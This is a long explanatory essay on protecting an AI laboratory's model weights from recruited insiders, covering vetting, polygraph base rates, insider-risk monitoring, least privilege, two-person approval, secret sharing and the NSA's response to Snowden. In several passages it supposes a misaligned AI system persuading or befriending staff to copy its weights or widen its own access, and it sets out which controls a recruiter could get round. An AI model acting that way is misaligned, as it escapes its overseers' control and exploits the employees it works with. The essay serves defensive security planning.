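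A forewarning works by exposing a motive that the target might have missed, so it is a plausible defence against recruitment by persuasion or deception. The motive behind a bribe or a threat is usually obvious, and the studies offer almost no evidence that warnings would help against either.

The average also doesn't show how the most susceptible people responded. A 48% cut in average attitude change could mean that everyone moved about half as far, or that most people stopped moving while a few moved as far as ever. The second outcome would hardly hinder a recruiter who needs only one person. Hackenburg and colleagues looked at 49 subgroups, and AI beat the human persuaders by a significant margin in 45 of them. But those were broad groups, sorted by characteristics such as demographics and politics, and each result was again an average.

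Phishing tests come closer to showing how many people are unusually easy to fool, because they test the same people repeatedly. At UC San Diego Health, 3.5% of staff, or roughly 700 people, failed at least four tests in eight months. The overall failure rate was about 13% per email, so if everyone had been equally likely to click, only about 1% would have failed that often. Hydari and colleagues likewise conclude that most repeat clicking is due to differences between employees rather than the effects of earlier tests.

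Training may help these people least. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier study in which an organisation gave an intensive course to people who had failed five or more tests in two years. Over the next five tests, they still failed more often than their co-workers.

The people in the tail change over time, though. More than half of the hospital's staff (56%) clicked at least once, and hundreds who had passed seven tests in a row failed the eighth. Someone can be careful for months and then get an email that happens to fit that day's worries. An organisation that trained only its repeat offenders would miss most of the people a patient attacker could eventually catch, which is a good reason to make everyone harder to persuade. The people most open to bribery may be a different few, and phishing tests can't identify them, because clicking on a link about holiday policy doesn't show that a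 person would take a bribe.

### Reporting may matter more than resisting

For a large workforce, raising the report rate can do more than lowering *p*, at least when the recruiter doesn't know who is susceptible. The evidence on phishing reports is also more encouraging than the evidence on clicks. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain et al., 2021), which describes a 15-month trial, estimates that if 100 employees at a company received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would very probably arrive within five minutes. Most people who reported emails were right most of the time, and most of those who were always wrong had reported only once.

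Training may also do more for reporting than for resistance. Verizon found that recent training goes with a fourfold higher report rate, but DomainTools, which quotes that finding, still describes click rates as a concern. Ho and colleagues found that having recently completed the yearly course made no difference to clicks. Both results fit this pattern, though they come from different organisations, and people who are up to date with their training may be more conscientious anyway. Employees can also report after clicking, so a recruit who has been tricked may still raise the alarm, which a bribed one is unlikely to do.

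Hydari and colleagues found a lower average report rate of 5.6%, and most staff rarely reported. Those who had reported one test email reported the next 42.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for everyone else. This difference doesn't affect a recruiter who picks people at random, because the chance of success then depends only on the average rate. But at a *p* of 1%, a recruiter who could recognise and avoid the habitual reporters would raise the chance of a successful campaign from about 15% to 20%.

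Reporting an email usually takes one click and accuses nobody in particular. An employee who reports a bribe may have to explain why she kept talking to the man who offered it, and one who reports a blackmailer may have to reveal the secret. Phishing tests can't measure how often people in that position come forward. People also have to notice a problem before they can report it, and four out of five participants in *AI Watchdog* flagged nothing. The engineers who came to doubt the safety test would have nothing to report either, because they would think a useful tool had given them a good argument.

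## Vetting staff and watching for signs of recruitment

Training may help least with the people who are easiest to fool, so a company can also try to identify them. It can vet staff through background checks and monitor them for signs that someone is becoming easier to recruit or has already been recruited. Both methods depend on picking out a few individuals from a large staff.

### What a background check looks for

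An ordinary employer usually buys a commercial check, which covers criminal records and confirms where the applicant has worked. Governments check much more before they let someone handle secrets. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), US investigators examine a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, substance use, mental health treatment, job history and social media. Applicants fill in long forms, give fingerprints and may have to take a polygraph test. Those who answer falsely can lose the job and face legal penalties.

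Most of these questions are meant to find something a recruiter could use. A person with heavy debts may take a bribe, one with a secret drug habit could be blackmailed, and one with close ties abroad may feel loyal to another government or worry about relatives living under it. Investigators weigh the answers together, because a debt that an applicant has declared and is paying off matters less than one she has hidden from her husband.

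These checks are a reasonable defence against bribes and threats. They can also expose an applicant who isn't who he claims to be. Gekker and colleagues point to North Korean operatives who used stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get IT jobs at US companies. An in-person interview and a fingerprint check would make this kind of fraud much harder.

Background checks help much less against deception or persuasion. An AI system that has worked with an employee for months can try to recruit her through argument or companionship, whether or not she is in debt. An interviewer might even favour an applicant for taking moral questions seriously, although that trait could make him easier to win over to an AI system's cause.

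Loneliness might be a better clue to who would respond to a friendly AI, and an investigator who talks to an applicant's friends could notice it. But plenty of people are lonely, especially after moving to a new city for work, and most of them would never betray an employer. The clearance questions also predate AI recruiters, so nobody knows whether the answers predict who an AI could recruit.

The evidence is thin for human recruiters too. Martin and Mercer (2025) write in *I'm Sorry Dave* that personnel security relies heavily on established practices, many of which have little empirical support. Better evidence would be hard to get. An organisation never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have betrayed it, and it may not detect a betrayal by someone it hired if that person hides it well.

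### Checking again after people are hired

Martin and Mercer also report that most known insiders began to act against their organisations after they joined, and that few joined with hostile plans. That count leaves out infiltrators who were never caught, so the true share who joined with hostile plans may be higher. Even so, a check at hiring can't reveal a divorce, a gambling habit or a grudge that starts three years later.

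Repeating the check helps, but how much depends on how often the company does it. If it repeats the check every five years, an employee whose finances collapse at a random time will go two and a half years on average before the next one. Continuous evaluation shortens that gap by monitoring for changes between full checks, such as sudden debts, unexplained money or a new pattern of foreign travel. If a reviewer decides that a change needs an explanation, the simplest way to get one is usually to ask the employee.

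Gekker and colleagues want companies to update checks at intervals and whenever someone's access changes significantly. An engineer who moves from the billing system to the model weights would get a new check at that point, even if she had passed one the year before. These checks wouldn't detect a change of belief, which doesn't show in a bank account or a travel record.

### Ten spies among ten thousand staff

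Even a good test works poorly when the people it is meant to find are very rare. The standard example comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which reviewed the evidence on using polygraphs to screen staff. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses them to judge whether the person is lying. The council imagined testing 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, with a polygraph more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. The examiner can set the test to catch most of the spies or to clear most of the loyal staff.

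| Result | Set to catch most spies | Set to avoid false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal staff who fail the test | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Everyone who fails | 1,606 | 41 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The council's totals add up, and the last row, which follows from them, shows that a failed test is weak evidence that someone is a spy. At the first setting, the test wrongly fails only 16% of loyal staff, but that is about 1,600 of nearly ten thousand people. Eight spies also fail, so about 200 people fail for every spy among them.

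The second setting classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but it lets eight of the ten spies keep their jobs, and passing everyone without a test would be right 99.9% of the time. If a test caught eight of the ten spies, it could wrongly fail only about eight loyal employees for half of the people it failed to be spies. That is roughly a two-hundredth of the number wrongly failed at the first setting.

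Doctors also screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The council found no such follow-up for the polygraph and concluded that a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation, never directly to a penalty. This is fairer to loyal staff, but if each of the 1,606 investigations took a week, they would keep about 35 investigators busy for a year.

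The real test is probably less accurate than the imagined one. The council drew its accuracy estimates from 57 studies, all about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. Screening questions are vaguer, and a person can be unsure whether something he once said to a friend counts as revealing a secret. A trained spy may also be able to control his responses. Truthful people from stigmatised groups may show the same stress as liars, so a laboratory that relied on such a test could suspect its minority staff more often without anyone intending it.

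The council did think polygraphs could deter people from spying or from applying for sensitive jobs, and could draw out confessions. Those benefits depend on people believing that the test works, whether or not it does. But managers may believe it too and relax their other precautions.

The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories prompted much of the council's discussion, later cut the number of employees it tested from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing a tenth as many people produces about a tenth as many false alarms. But someone who fails is no more likely to be a spy unless spies are more common among those still tested.

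### Applying the same error rates to susceptible staff

Susceptibility to recruitment is probably harder to detect than spying. A polygraph is meant to catch lies about what a person has done, and an employee nobody has approached yet has nothing to lie about. An unwitting recruit would also pass, since she believes she has done nothing wrong.

Suppose, generously, that a company had a test for susceptibility that worked as well as the council's imaginary polygraph at its first setting. It gives the test to the thousand employees described earlier, of whom ten would agree half the time and the rest never would. The test flags eight of the ten, along with about 158 of the others. If the company takes all 166 off sensitive work, about a sixth of its staff, two susceptible people remain, and a recruiter who can approach everyone still has a 75% chance of recruiting at least one of them.

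The same test helps a company much more if it has already shortened its access list. The recruiter's chance is just under 10% if the company picks twenty people at random from the whole thousand, but about 2.4% if it picks them from the 834 who passed. Vetting cuts the risk about fourfold because the company has only twenty places to fill and can pass over many trustworthy people.

### How an insider-risk programme works

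Insider-risk programmes combine many weak clues about a person's behaviour. Some are computer activity, such as a large download or a login at an odd hour. Others come from personnel records, which may show that someone has missed a promotion or handed in his notice. Colleagues provide more when they notice that a cheerful person has turned bitter or started asking about projects unrelated to his job.

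A small team, typically from security, personnel and the legal department, puts the clues together. Suppose an engineer downloads safety-test files at two in the morning. The computer log doesn't show whether he has been recruited or is a new father working when he can. His manager may know about the baby, or may know that he has been angry for months and has a new friend who pays him generously for "consulting". The team might then offer help, talk to him, temporarily narrow his access or open an investigation. Nuclear sites and high-security biological laboratories run similar formal programmes.

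Monitoring, like the polygraph, produces far more false alarms than real detections when recruits are rare, and it is worse in one respect because the software checks every employee every day. Suppose it monitors a thousand employees for 250 working days and wrongly flags one employee-day in a thousand. That gives 250 false alarms a year. If there is one real recruit and the software flags him once, only one alarm in 251 is genuine, and a bored analyst may well dismiss it. Monitoring only the twenty people who can copy the model weights cuts the false alarms to about five a year, few enough for the team to investigate each one properly.

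AI companies are expanding this work. The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, published in November 2026, describes them hiring former intelligence officers, mostly at salaries from $200,000 to about $500,000. One former CIA officer teaches executives to be wary of meetings at gyms and coffee shops that seem accidental. Revelio Labs, which tracks hiring, says counter-intelligence hiring by leading AI firms is new.

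### The recording device at OpenAI

A recent criminal case gives some idea of what such a programme might encounter. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized audio recorder behind a television in a conference room used by executives and government officials. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), the company said it used its own AI to identify the employee who had planted it. Federal prosecutors have charged a Saudi engineer with illegally intercepting communications. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

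Debt is an unlikely explanation. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, he earned $385,000 a year and received a $2.2 million share grant when he joined. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly urged him to come home and join an AI initiative, and told him the kingdom needed him more than the United States did. If that is accurate, the appeal was to his patriotism and career.

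The case doesn't establish that anyone recruited him to make recordings. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* notes that the indictment doesn't charge him with espionage or theft of trade secrets. He denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government.

A check on foreign contacts might have found the messages, but many innocent employees also have influential friends in the country where they grew up. His searches at work would have been a more specific clue. A court filing described in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* alleges that he used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet its ministers. An engineer with no part in those visits would have little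 reason to search for this, although a Saudi engineer might just be curious.

The company couldn't see other parts of the alleged preparation. Prosecutors say he used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build the recorder. They also say they found recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September. Someone had therefore probably been recording for weeks before the security team found this device, although the prosecutors' dates imply that the team found it within two days of its installation. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

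### Watching the AI system instead of the staff

If the recruiter is the company's own AI system, the company can record everything the recruiter writes, which it could never do with a foreign spy. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, recommends that AI laboratories log the inputs and outputs of their internal models. The recommendation is meant for export control, since a powerful model can generate restricted information on demand, but the same logs could show an assistant cultivating an employee.

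Searching the logs for signs of recruitment also eases the problem of rare events. A change in one employee's mood is hard to interpret, but an assistant that keeps steering hundreds of conversations towards wider access for itself may produce a visible pattern. Reviewers who found the pattern could then warn everyone the assistant had spoken to, including people who hadn't noticed anything.

Logging won't catch every recruitment attempt. A person could use an outside AI system to write to employees at home, and a model could word each request to look harmless to reviewers. Employees may also resent having their conversations read. Someone who has been telling a work assistant about his divorce would probably move to a private chatbot, where the company couldn't see an attempt to exploit him.

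### Staff who hide their troubles

Vetting can make employees easier to recruit by giving them reasons to hide their problems. If investigators ask about mental health treatment, an employee who fears for her access has a reason not to see a doctor. If she could lose her job over debt, she may borrow from someone who won't appear on a credit record. She then has a secret that a blackmailer can threaten to reveal.

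By the earlier formula, a recruiter who approaches people one at a time until somebody reports him succeeds about 5% of the time when *p* is 1% and the report rate is 20%. Suppose strict vetting halves *p* to 0.5% but makes people so anxious about drawing attention to themselves that the report rate drops to 5%. His chance of success rises to about 9%, so the company is easier to attack even though its staff are less susceptible.

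Supporters of insider-risk programmes can reply that a programme could treat most reports about a colleague as a reason to help, and take disciplinary action only rarely. An employee in debt could get a loan or financial advice. One going through a bad divorce could move to less sensitive work for a few months on the same pay, with a clear route back. People would then have more reason to report their own problems, and would feel less like informers when they reported a friend's.

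The company can't promise complete secrecy, because a confidential adviser who learns that someone is threatening an administrator to get at the weights has to tell the security team. It can make a narrower promise, for instance that no one will ever lose access just for seeking treatment or declaring a debt. Staff will judge that promise by what happens to the first few people who rely on it.

### Clearances for AI laboratories

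Gekker and colleagues want the US government to help private AI laboratories run checks closer to those for security clearances. The government could extend its existing clearance process to researchers in sensitive roles, or it could run only parts of an investigation, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a formal clearance. They propose several levels of vetting, and each person's access to systems and weights would depend on their level.

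They argue that the laboratories now face the same kind of threat as defence contractors but screen their staff like ordinary technology companies. A commercial check can't reveal contact with a foreign intelligence service, and one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. Besides the North Korean operatives, they cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. He was a genuine employee, so an identity check would not have stopped him. Vetting could probably have helped only through checks made after he was hired.

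Clearances would also let employees read classified warnings about who is targeting the company and how. A security team that knows a foreign service is approaching researchers at conferences can tell staff to expect it.

The proposal came out of interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. They ranked it tenth for cost-effectiveness among the security measures they considered, and did not place it among the ten most important. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from some of its other recommendations. Irregular sells security testing and auditing to AI laboratories, and Watertight AI makes tools for monitoring AI agents. In their disclosure, the authors list red-teaming, audits, partnerships and standards among the overlaps, but not vetting, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias.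 The declared interests are therefore a weak reason to doubt this proposal, and the lack of evidence that clearances prevent recruitment is a stronger one.

Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that overly restrictive checks can slow research, make a laboratory less attractive to talented people, and create single points of failure. If only two people have clearance to repair a critical system, a recruiter knows whom to approach, and so does anyone who wants to disable the system.

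The US government took up part of the idea on 5 June 2026, when President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI technology. The partnerships "may include" help with vetting staff, but the memorandum doesn't require officials to offer that help or companies to accept it.

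### The dispute over foreign staff

A week after the memorandum, on 12 June, the government took a much blunter step when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate users by nationality, so it switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

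Anthropic understood that the order arose from officials' concern about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and it objected that the flaws found with this technique were minor and that other public models could find them too. The order was not a response to suspected spying by staff, but it showed how quickly a nationality rule could shut out part of a laboratory's workforce. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* said that so many foreigners work on such models at the major laboratories that a general rule might make developing them unprofitable or even illegal.

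On 26 June, a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, but the legal question remained open. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had for years held that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's powers.

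Some people want tighter limits on foreign staff. In Mint's *AI national security threat*, Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, calls foreign nationals' access to AI companies' secrets a national security threat. She points out that a spy can learn a great deal from a company's plans and partners without stealing a model. That is a good reason to guard more than the model weights, but an American employee could sell the same plans.

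Nationality is a very crude way to find recruits. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Many of them may be US citizens, so a ban on foreign nationals would affect fewer people. But a company that treated the whole group as suspect would flag about 700 of every 1,000 researchers, compared with 160 for the polygraph at its more sensitive setting, and would miss every recruit born and educated in the United States.

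Nationality is somewhat relevant to recruitment by a foreign government, which may appeal to a person's loyalty or threaten their family. A misaligned AI system has no country and could try its arguments on anyone, so nationality has no obvious bearing on whom it might recruit.

Suspicion based on origin also does harm. In 2024, when Google and OpenAI were reportedly tightening staff checks, PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* relayed fears of growing xenophobia in an industry with many workers of Asian ancestry. People who expect their employer to distrust them may be slower to report an approach from their home country, or may leave. The Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, argued in March 2026 that excluding people by nationality would shrink American research and help China, and favoured targeted safeguards in sensitive fields.

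Just Security sets out one version of those safeguards, in which the depth of a check depends on what the person can access. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models or test them for weapons-related abilities would also answer questions about their foreign ties. The few who can move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would fill out detailed questionnaires and be vetted continuously.

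The questions about foreign ties come from existing arms-export rules, which cover regular travel, continuing contacts and business interests and do not treat nationality alone as a bar. That is fairer than a ban, but it still weighs more heavily on immigrants, because almost anyone who calls family in their home country has continuing contacts abroad. However, the same rules include a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals, so Just Security expects that laboratories may have to keep them off tests designed to draw out weapons information.

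State law also complicates vetting. Most of the leading American laboratories have their headquarters in California, where an employer that commissions an outside investigation into someone's background must tell the person what it covers, get written consent and offer a copy of the report. Just Security quotes a counter-espionage specialist who told the Senate that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they can't safely show an applicant a counter-intelligence assessment. One proposal is for the government to keep the sensitive findings and give the company only a recommendation.

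The rule exists for a good reason, though, because an applicant who sees the report can point out that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name. If the government sends only a recommendation, neither she nor the company can catch the mistake. The people being sought are also so rare that most of those flagged will be innocent. An independent reviewer with access to the file could hear the applicant's side without revealing the sources.

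To match checks to each person's access, a company also needs to know who can reach what. The Indian Express, citing people familiar with OpenAI's practices, reports that anyone there with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many of its projects. A company organised like that would need to run the deeper checks on a large part of its staff, and would get correspondingly more false alarms.

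## The case for limiting what one person can do

An engineer who can't open the file containing a model's weights can't copy it, whether she is in debt, in love or convinced that the model deserves to be free. The company doesn't need to know her motive or how good the recruiter is. If only twenty of its thousand employees can access the weights, a recruiter who won over the other 980 still wouldn't have a copy, though some of them might help him reach the twenty.

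Warnings and training that make people harder to recruit may not keep working. The trials measured how people responded to the persuaders of the time, and a more persuasive AI model could erase the gain. Limits on an insider's permissions would still hold, because persuading someone doesn't give them access they lack. A model that is also better at breaking into computers could get past those limits, but the remedy then is better software.

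Restricting access also stops both willing and deceived recruits, since neither can send a file they can't open. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards agency's catalogue of safeguards, recommends quickly disabling the accounts of high-risk people, including both those who intend harm and those "through whom adversaries will cause harm".

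The same limits prevent honest mistakes, so they can be worthwhile even if nobody ever tries to recruit the staff. In *Zero Touch Prod*, the Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) assume that each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. The chance of at least one such outage is then under 1.4% for a team of 14, but more than 75% across a hundred services with 14 engineers each. They also argue that faulty automation needs fixing only once, whereas people join and leave a team all the time. Training also has to be repeated for every new employee.

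A company can test its access rules before anyone attacks them. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a Google book on secure systems, recommends writing down what each job requires, listing actions that someone in that job might attempt, and checking that the system allows or blocks each one as expected. For example, software could try to open the weights from all thousand accounts overnight to check whether exactly twenty succeed. The company can't test employees' resistance to recruitment the same way, by offering all thousand of them a bribe. Access tests cover only the routes that somebody thought to try, so the chapter also recommends monitoring where the tests have gaps.

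Limiting what each person can do may even protect the staff. A blackmailer who knows that an administrator can't do what he wants has little to gain by threatening her.

These arguments are strongest when the company removes access completely. Requiring a second person's approval is a weaker limit, because a recruiter can approach that person too.

### Access that expires

NIST's definition of least privilege covers programs acting for users as well as the users themselves, which is useful now that staff hand work to AI agents. For example, an agent that organizes an engineer's calendar shouldn't inherit her access to the model weights.

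Access should also end with the task. An engineer who has to repair a storage fault might get access for four hours, after which the system withdraws it automatically. NIST recommends automatic removal for temporary and emergency accounts, so that it doesn't depend on when an administrator gets round to it. If each of the twenty people needs the weights for four hours in a forty-hour week, only two of them on average have access at any moment. A recruit can still wait for his turn or invent a fault, but he has to make a request each time, and someone may question it. When access expires, the company also has to close any files the user still has open, because some systems check permission only when a user opens a file.

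Narrow tools further limit the damage one insider can do. An engineer who logs in to a server with full control can do almost anything there, and the log may record little more than her login. If she has only a tool that restarts the server, she can do nothing else, and the log records exactly what she did.

These limits slow people down. If two hundred engineers each waited fifteen minutes for access twice a day, the company would lose a hundred hours of work daily. Barrett and colleagues therefore advise sorting data and actions by the damage they could do and reserving the strictest controls for the most damaging. In their example, anyone in the company can read public data, groups with a business reason can read sensitive data, and nobody has permanent access to the most sensitive data.

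### Splitting a job and adding a second person

Some people need dangerous access to do their jobs. For those jobs, NIST says separation of duties helps reduce the risk of malicious activity "without collusion". One of its examples is that the staff who control access should not also control the audit logs. An administrator who controlled both could give a friend access to the weights and then erase the log entry.

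Multi-party authorization, which NIST calls dual authorization or two-person control, requires two people to approve the same action. NIST suggests rotating the duty so that the same pair doesn't always work together. It also tells organisations to weigh the risk of delay when public safety depends on an immediate response.

The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* states the premise behind both measures, that collusion between two or more people is much less likely than one person misbehaving alone. If two particular employees each have a 1% chance of agreeing, the chance that both do is one in 10,000, provided they decide independently. Under the guideline, offices where a single person does everything have to compensate with measures such as closer personnel security and more auditing, so a small organisation still ends up relying on making its staff harder to recruit.

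### Delays, data limits and logs

Even after two people have approved an action, a delay gives others a chance to stop it. Suppose the system delays every approved copy of the weights by a day and notifies all twenty people on the access list. If the requester and the approver are both recruits, the other eighteen can still object. Even if each has only a one-in-twenty chance of reading the notice and questioning it, the chance that at least one will do so is 60%.

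Delays are most valuable before actions that nobody can undo. The company can let other actions go ahead immediately, as long as it keeps the ability to reverse them. For example, if deleted files remain recoverable for thirty days, a recruited administrator who wipes the safety-test results causes temporary disruption but no permanent loss, unless he can also empty the recovery store.

A limit on outgoing data also gives defenders more time to notice a theft. If the weights fill a terabyte and the network lets only five gigabytes a day leave the building, copying them out would take 200 days. Two recruits could do it in 100 if each employee had a separate five-gigabyte allowance, so the limit should apply to the whole building. It should also cover disks that people carry out. Such limits protect large files much better than small ones, because half a model is close to useless, while a single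 page of plans may be worth stealing.

Logs don't block anything, but they make it harder for a recruit to hide what he has done. They are little help if he can edit them. NIST lists several ways to prevent that, including storage where entries can't be changed once written, a copy on a physically separate machine, and a rule that two people must approve any deletion.

### Splitting a key

If a company keeps an encrypted backup of its weights, somebody has to hold the key. If two people keep half each, either half makes the rest easier to guess, and losing one half means losing the backup. Secret sharing avoids both problems. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. A program turns the key into *n* shares, any *k* of which can rebuild it, while fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it.

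Take a tiny key, the number 7, with three holders, any two of whom can rebuild it. The program counts as if on a clock numbered from 0 to 10, so that 0 comes after 10. It secretly picks a random step, say 5, and keeps adding it to the key:

- The first share is 7 + 5 = 12, which is 1 on this clock.
- The second share is 1 + 5 = 6.
- The third share is 6 + 5 = 11, which is 0 on this clock.

The first two holders can find the step, 5, by comparing their shares, 1 and 6. Subtracting it from the first share gives 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 on the clock, so the key is 7. Any other pair can find it in a similar way. The first holder alone knows only that the key plus the step comes to 1 on the clock. The key could be 0 with a step of 1, or 3 with a step of 9, and every other possible key also matches exactly one step. Because the program chose the step at random, her share doesn't help her guess the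 key.

Real systems use numbers too large to guess. The shares in the example are points on a straight line, which any two of them determine. To require three holders, the program uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

If any two of three shares can rebuild the key, and each holder independently has a 1% chance of agreeing, a recruiter who approaches all three has about a 1 in 3,400 chance of getting enough shares. If rebuilding the key requires three of five shares, a recruiter who approaches all five has about a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the company can lose two shares without losing the backup.

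Secret sharing stops protecting the key once the holders rebuild it, because whoever controls the computer they use can copy the key and then use it without them. The holders can reduce that risk by rebuilding the key inside sealed hardware that uses it without revealing it. Secret sharing also doesn't protect the working copies of the model, which the company has to keep unlocked to serve its customers.

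### A request to copy the weights

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes limiting how many people can access model weights on their own authority. Researchers would work through secured programs that run their jobs for them. The paper also mentions that a misaligned AI system might recruit a malicious person to help copy out its weights.

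The following system is invented, but its basic sequence comes from the one Czapiński and Wolafka describe for changes to Google's live services. An engineer sends a command to an intermediary program, which carries it out only after an eligible colleague has reviewed and approved it.

Suppose the company opens a second data centre and needs a copy of its newest model there. Twenty people may request a copy, but only the copying program can open the file. An engineer on the storage team submits a request naming the model, the destination and the work ticket that explains the move. The program first checks that the destination is one of the company's own machines and that the ticket mentions this model. A request to send the weights to a rented server elsewhere fails this check, however persuasive the engineer is.

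The program then excludes the engineer and her three teammates and picks an approver at random from the remaining sixteen people, so a recruiter can't steer the request to a friend. The drawback is that someone from another team may not realise that the new data centre already has its copy. Barrett and colleagues discuss a similar choice about who should review logs. They usually favour a teammate, a manager or someone else who knows the work, but warn that closeness can reduce objectivity.

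The approver sees who is asking, which model she wants to copy, where it would go, when someone last copied it and how long the permission would last. These details come from the company's records, so a misleading message from the engineer can't change them. He also phones the manager in charge of the new data centre, using the number in the staff directory. The call is his best chance of catching a false story that the engineer herself believes. His approval covers only this file and this destination. The program stores a checksum, a short code that changes if the file does, so nobody can swap in another file between approval and copying.

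If he approves, the program sends the encrypted file straight to the other data centre, and the engineer never holds a copy. The permission expires after four hours. If he refuses or doesn't answer within a day, the request freezes, and she can't submit it to someone else. A security officer then asks both of them what happened. The cause will usually be an ordinary mistake, such as a mistyped name or an old ticket, and the officer should treat the conversation as routine so that people don't hesitate to refuse a colleague. But if the engineer says that an AI assistant told her the copy was urgent, the officer can check whether it has told other people the same thing.

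For each request, a separate machine records who asked, when, for what and why, and what the approver decided. The staff who run the copying program can't alter this record. The table shows what recruits in different jobs could do.

| Recruit | What one could do alone | What a second recruit would add |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Submit a false request and hope the approver believes it | A possible approver, whom the program would pick one time in sixteen |
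| Approver | Pass a bad request if one happens to reach him | Someone to submit the bad request |
| Engineer who maintains the copying program | Write a change that skips approval, which a reviewer should reject | A reviewer who accepts the change |
| Administrator of the log | Read the log and see which requests raised suspicion | The second approval needed to delete entries |
| Data-centre technician | Damage machines or take encrypted disks, if he is ever alone with them | A partner who looks away where the rule requires two people |

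A recruiter who can reach two people would therefore do best to recruit two engineers who maintain the copying program, if one can review the other's work. They wouldn't depend on the random draw, and changing the program would let them copy the weights repeatedly. The company should guard the program's code at least as carefully as the weights.

Emergency procedures can also let one person bypass approval. Google's system has a "break-glass" procedure, which lets an engineer act alone if the approval service fails. She has to give a reason, and the request should probably alert the security team. This makes sense for restarting a broken service, but copying weights is rarely so urgent, so the invented company could exclude it from the emergency procedure. Otherwise one recruit could declare an emergency and copy the weights before security responded.

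### What the NSA did after Snowden

Edward Snowden was a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii. Rappler reports that he was a system administrator with a top secret clearance, and that General Keith Alexander, then the agency's director, said there had been no red flags. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) says he took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013.

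Snowden's case shows how much a single vetted administrator could take, though it doesn't test resistance to a recruiter, because nobody has publicly shown that anyone recruited him. The NSA responded by trying to limit what one administrator could do alone. In July 2013, *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* (Schneier, 2013) relayed Alexander's announcement that an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present. Server rooms now required a team of two, and the agency had about 15,000 sites to fix.

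In August, Alexander went further, saying the agency was cutting its administrators by about 90% and automating much of their work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA to Lay Off 90% of IT System Admins*. HuffPost quotes him as wanting to "limit what people can take, what data they have and how we monitor that".

Dark Reading's *NSA Cuts 90% Of System Admin Jobs* gives Reuters' figure of about 1,000 administrators, so a 90% cut would have left roughly 100. If each had a 1% chance of agreeing, a recruiter who approached them all would have had a 63% chance of recruiting at least one, which is a good reason to combine the cut with a two-person rule. The article also quotes the journalist Kevin Poulsen, who joked that the NSA would turn 90% of its administrators into "disgruntled former employees". Staff who expect to lose their jobs may well be easier to recruit while they still have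 access.

Carrying out the plan proved harder. Congress ordered an audit, and Government Executive (2017) reported its findings after a freedom of information request produced a redacted copy. The NSA had drawn up 40 measures and told Congress in June 2015 that 34 were complete. The auditors examined seven they considered especially important.

| Measure | What the auditors found by 2016 |
|---|---|
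| Sort administrators into levels with different access | Done |
| Count administrators and remove access they didn't need | Done |
| Require two people in data centres and machine rooms | Partly done, with unlocked server racks at three of the four sites visited |
| Require a two-stage login for administrators | Partly done, with some high-risk users left out |
| Monitor everyone with privileged access by software | Not effectively done |
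| Reduce the number of people with privileged access | Not done, and the number rose |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not done, and the number rose |

The NSA's failure to reduce its number of privileged users is the most instructive. In the summer of 2013, the agency withdrew privileged access from a group of users and made them apply to get it back. That was a sensible start, but the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the agency then counted the result as a reduction even though the number of privileged users kept rising. The NSA couldn't document how many it had started with because it no longer had the spreadsheet that listed them.

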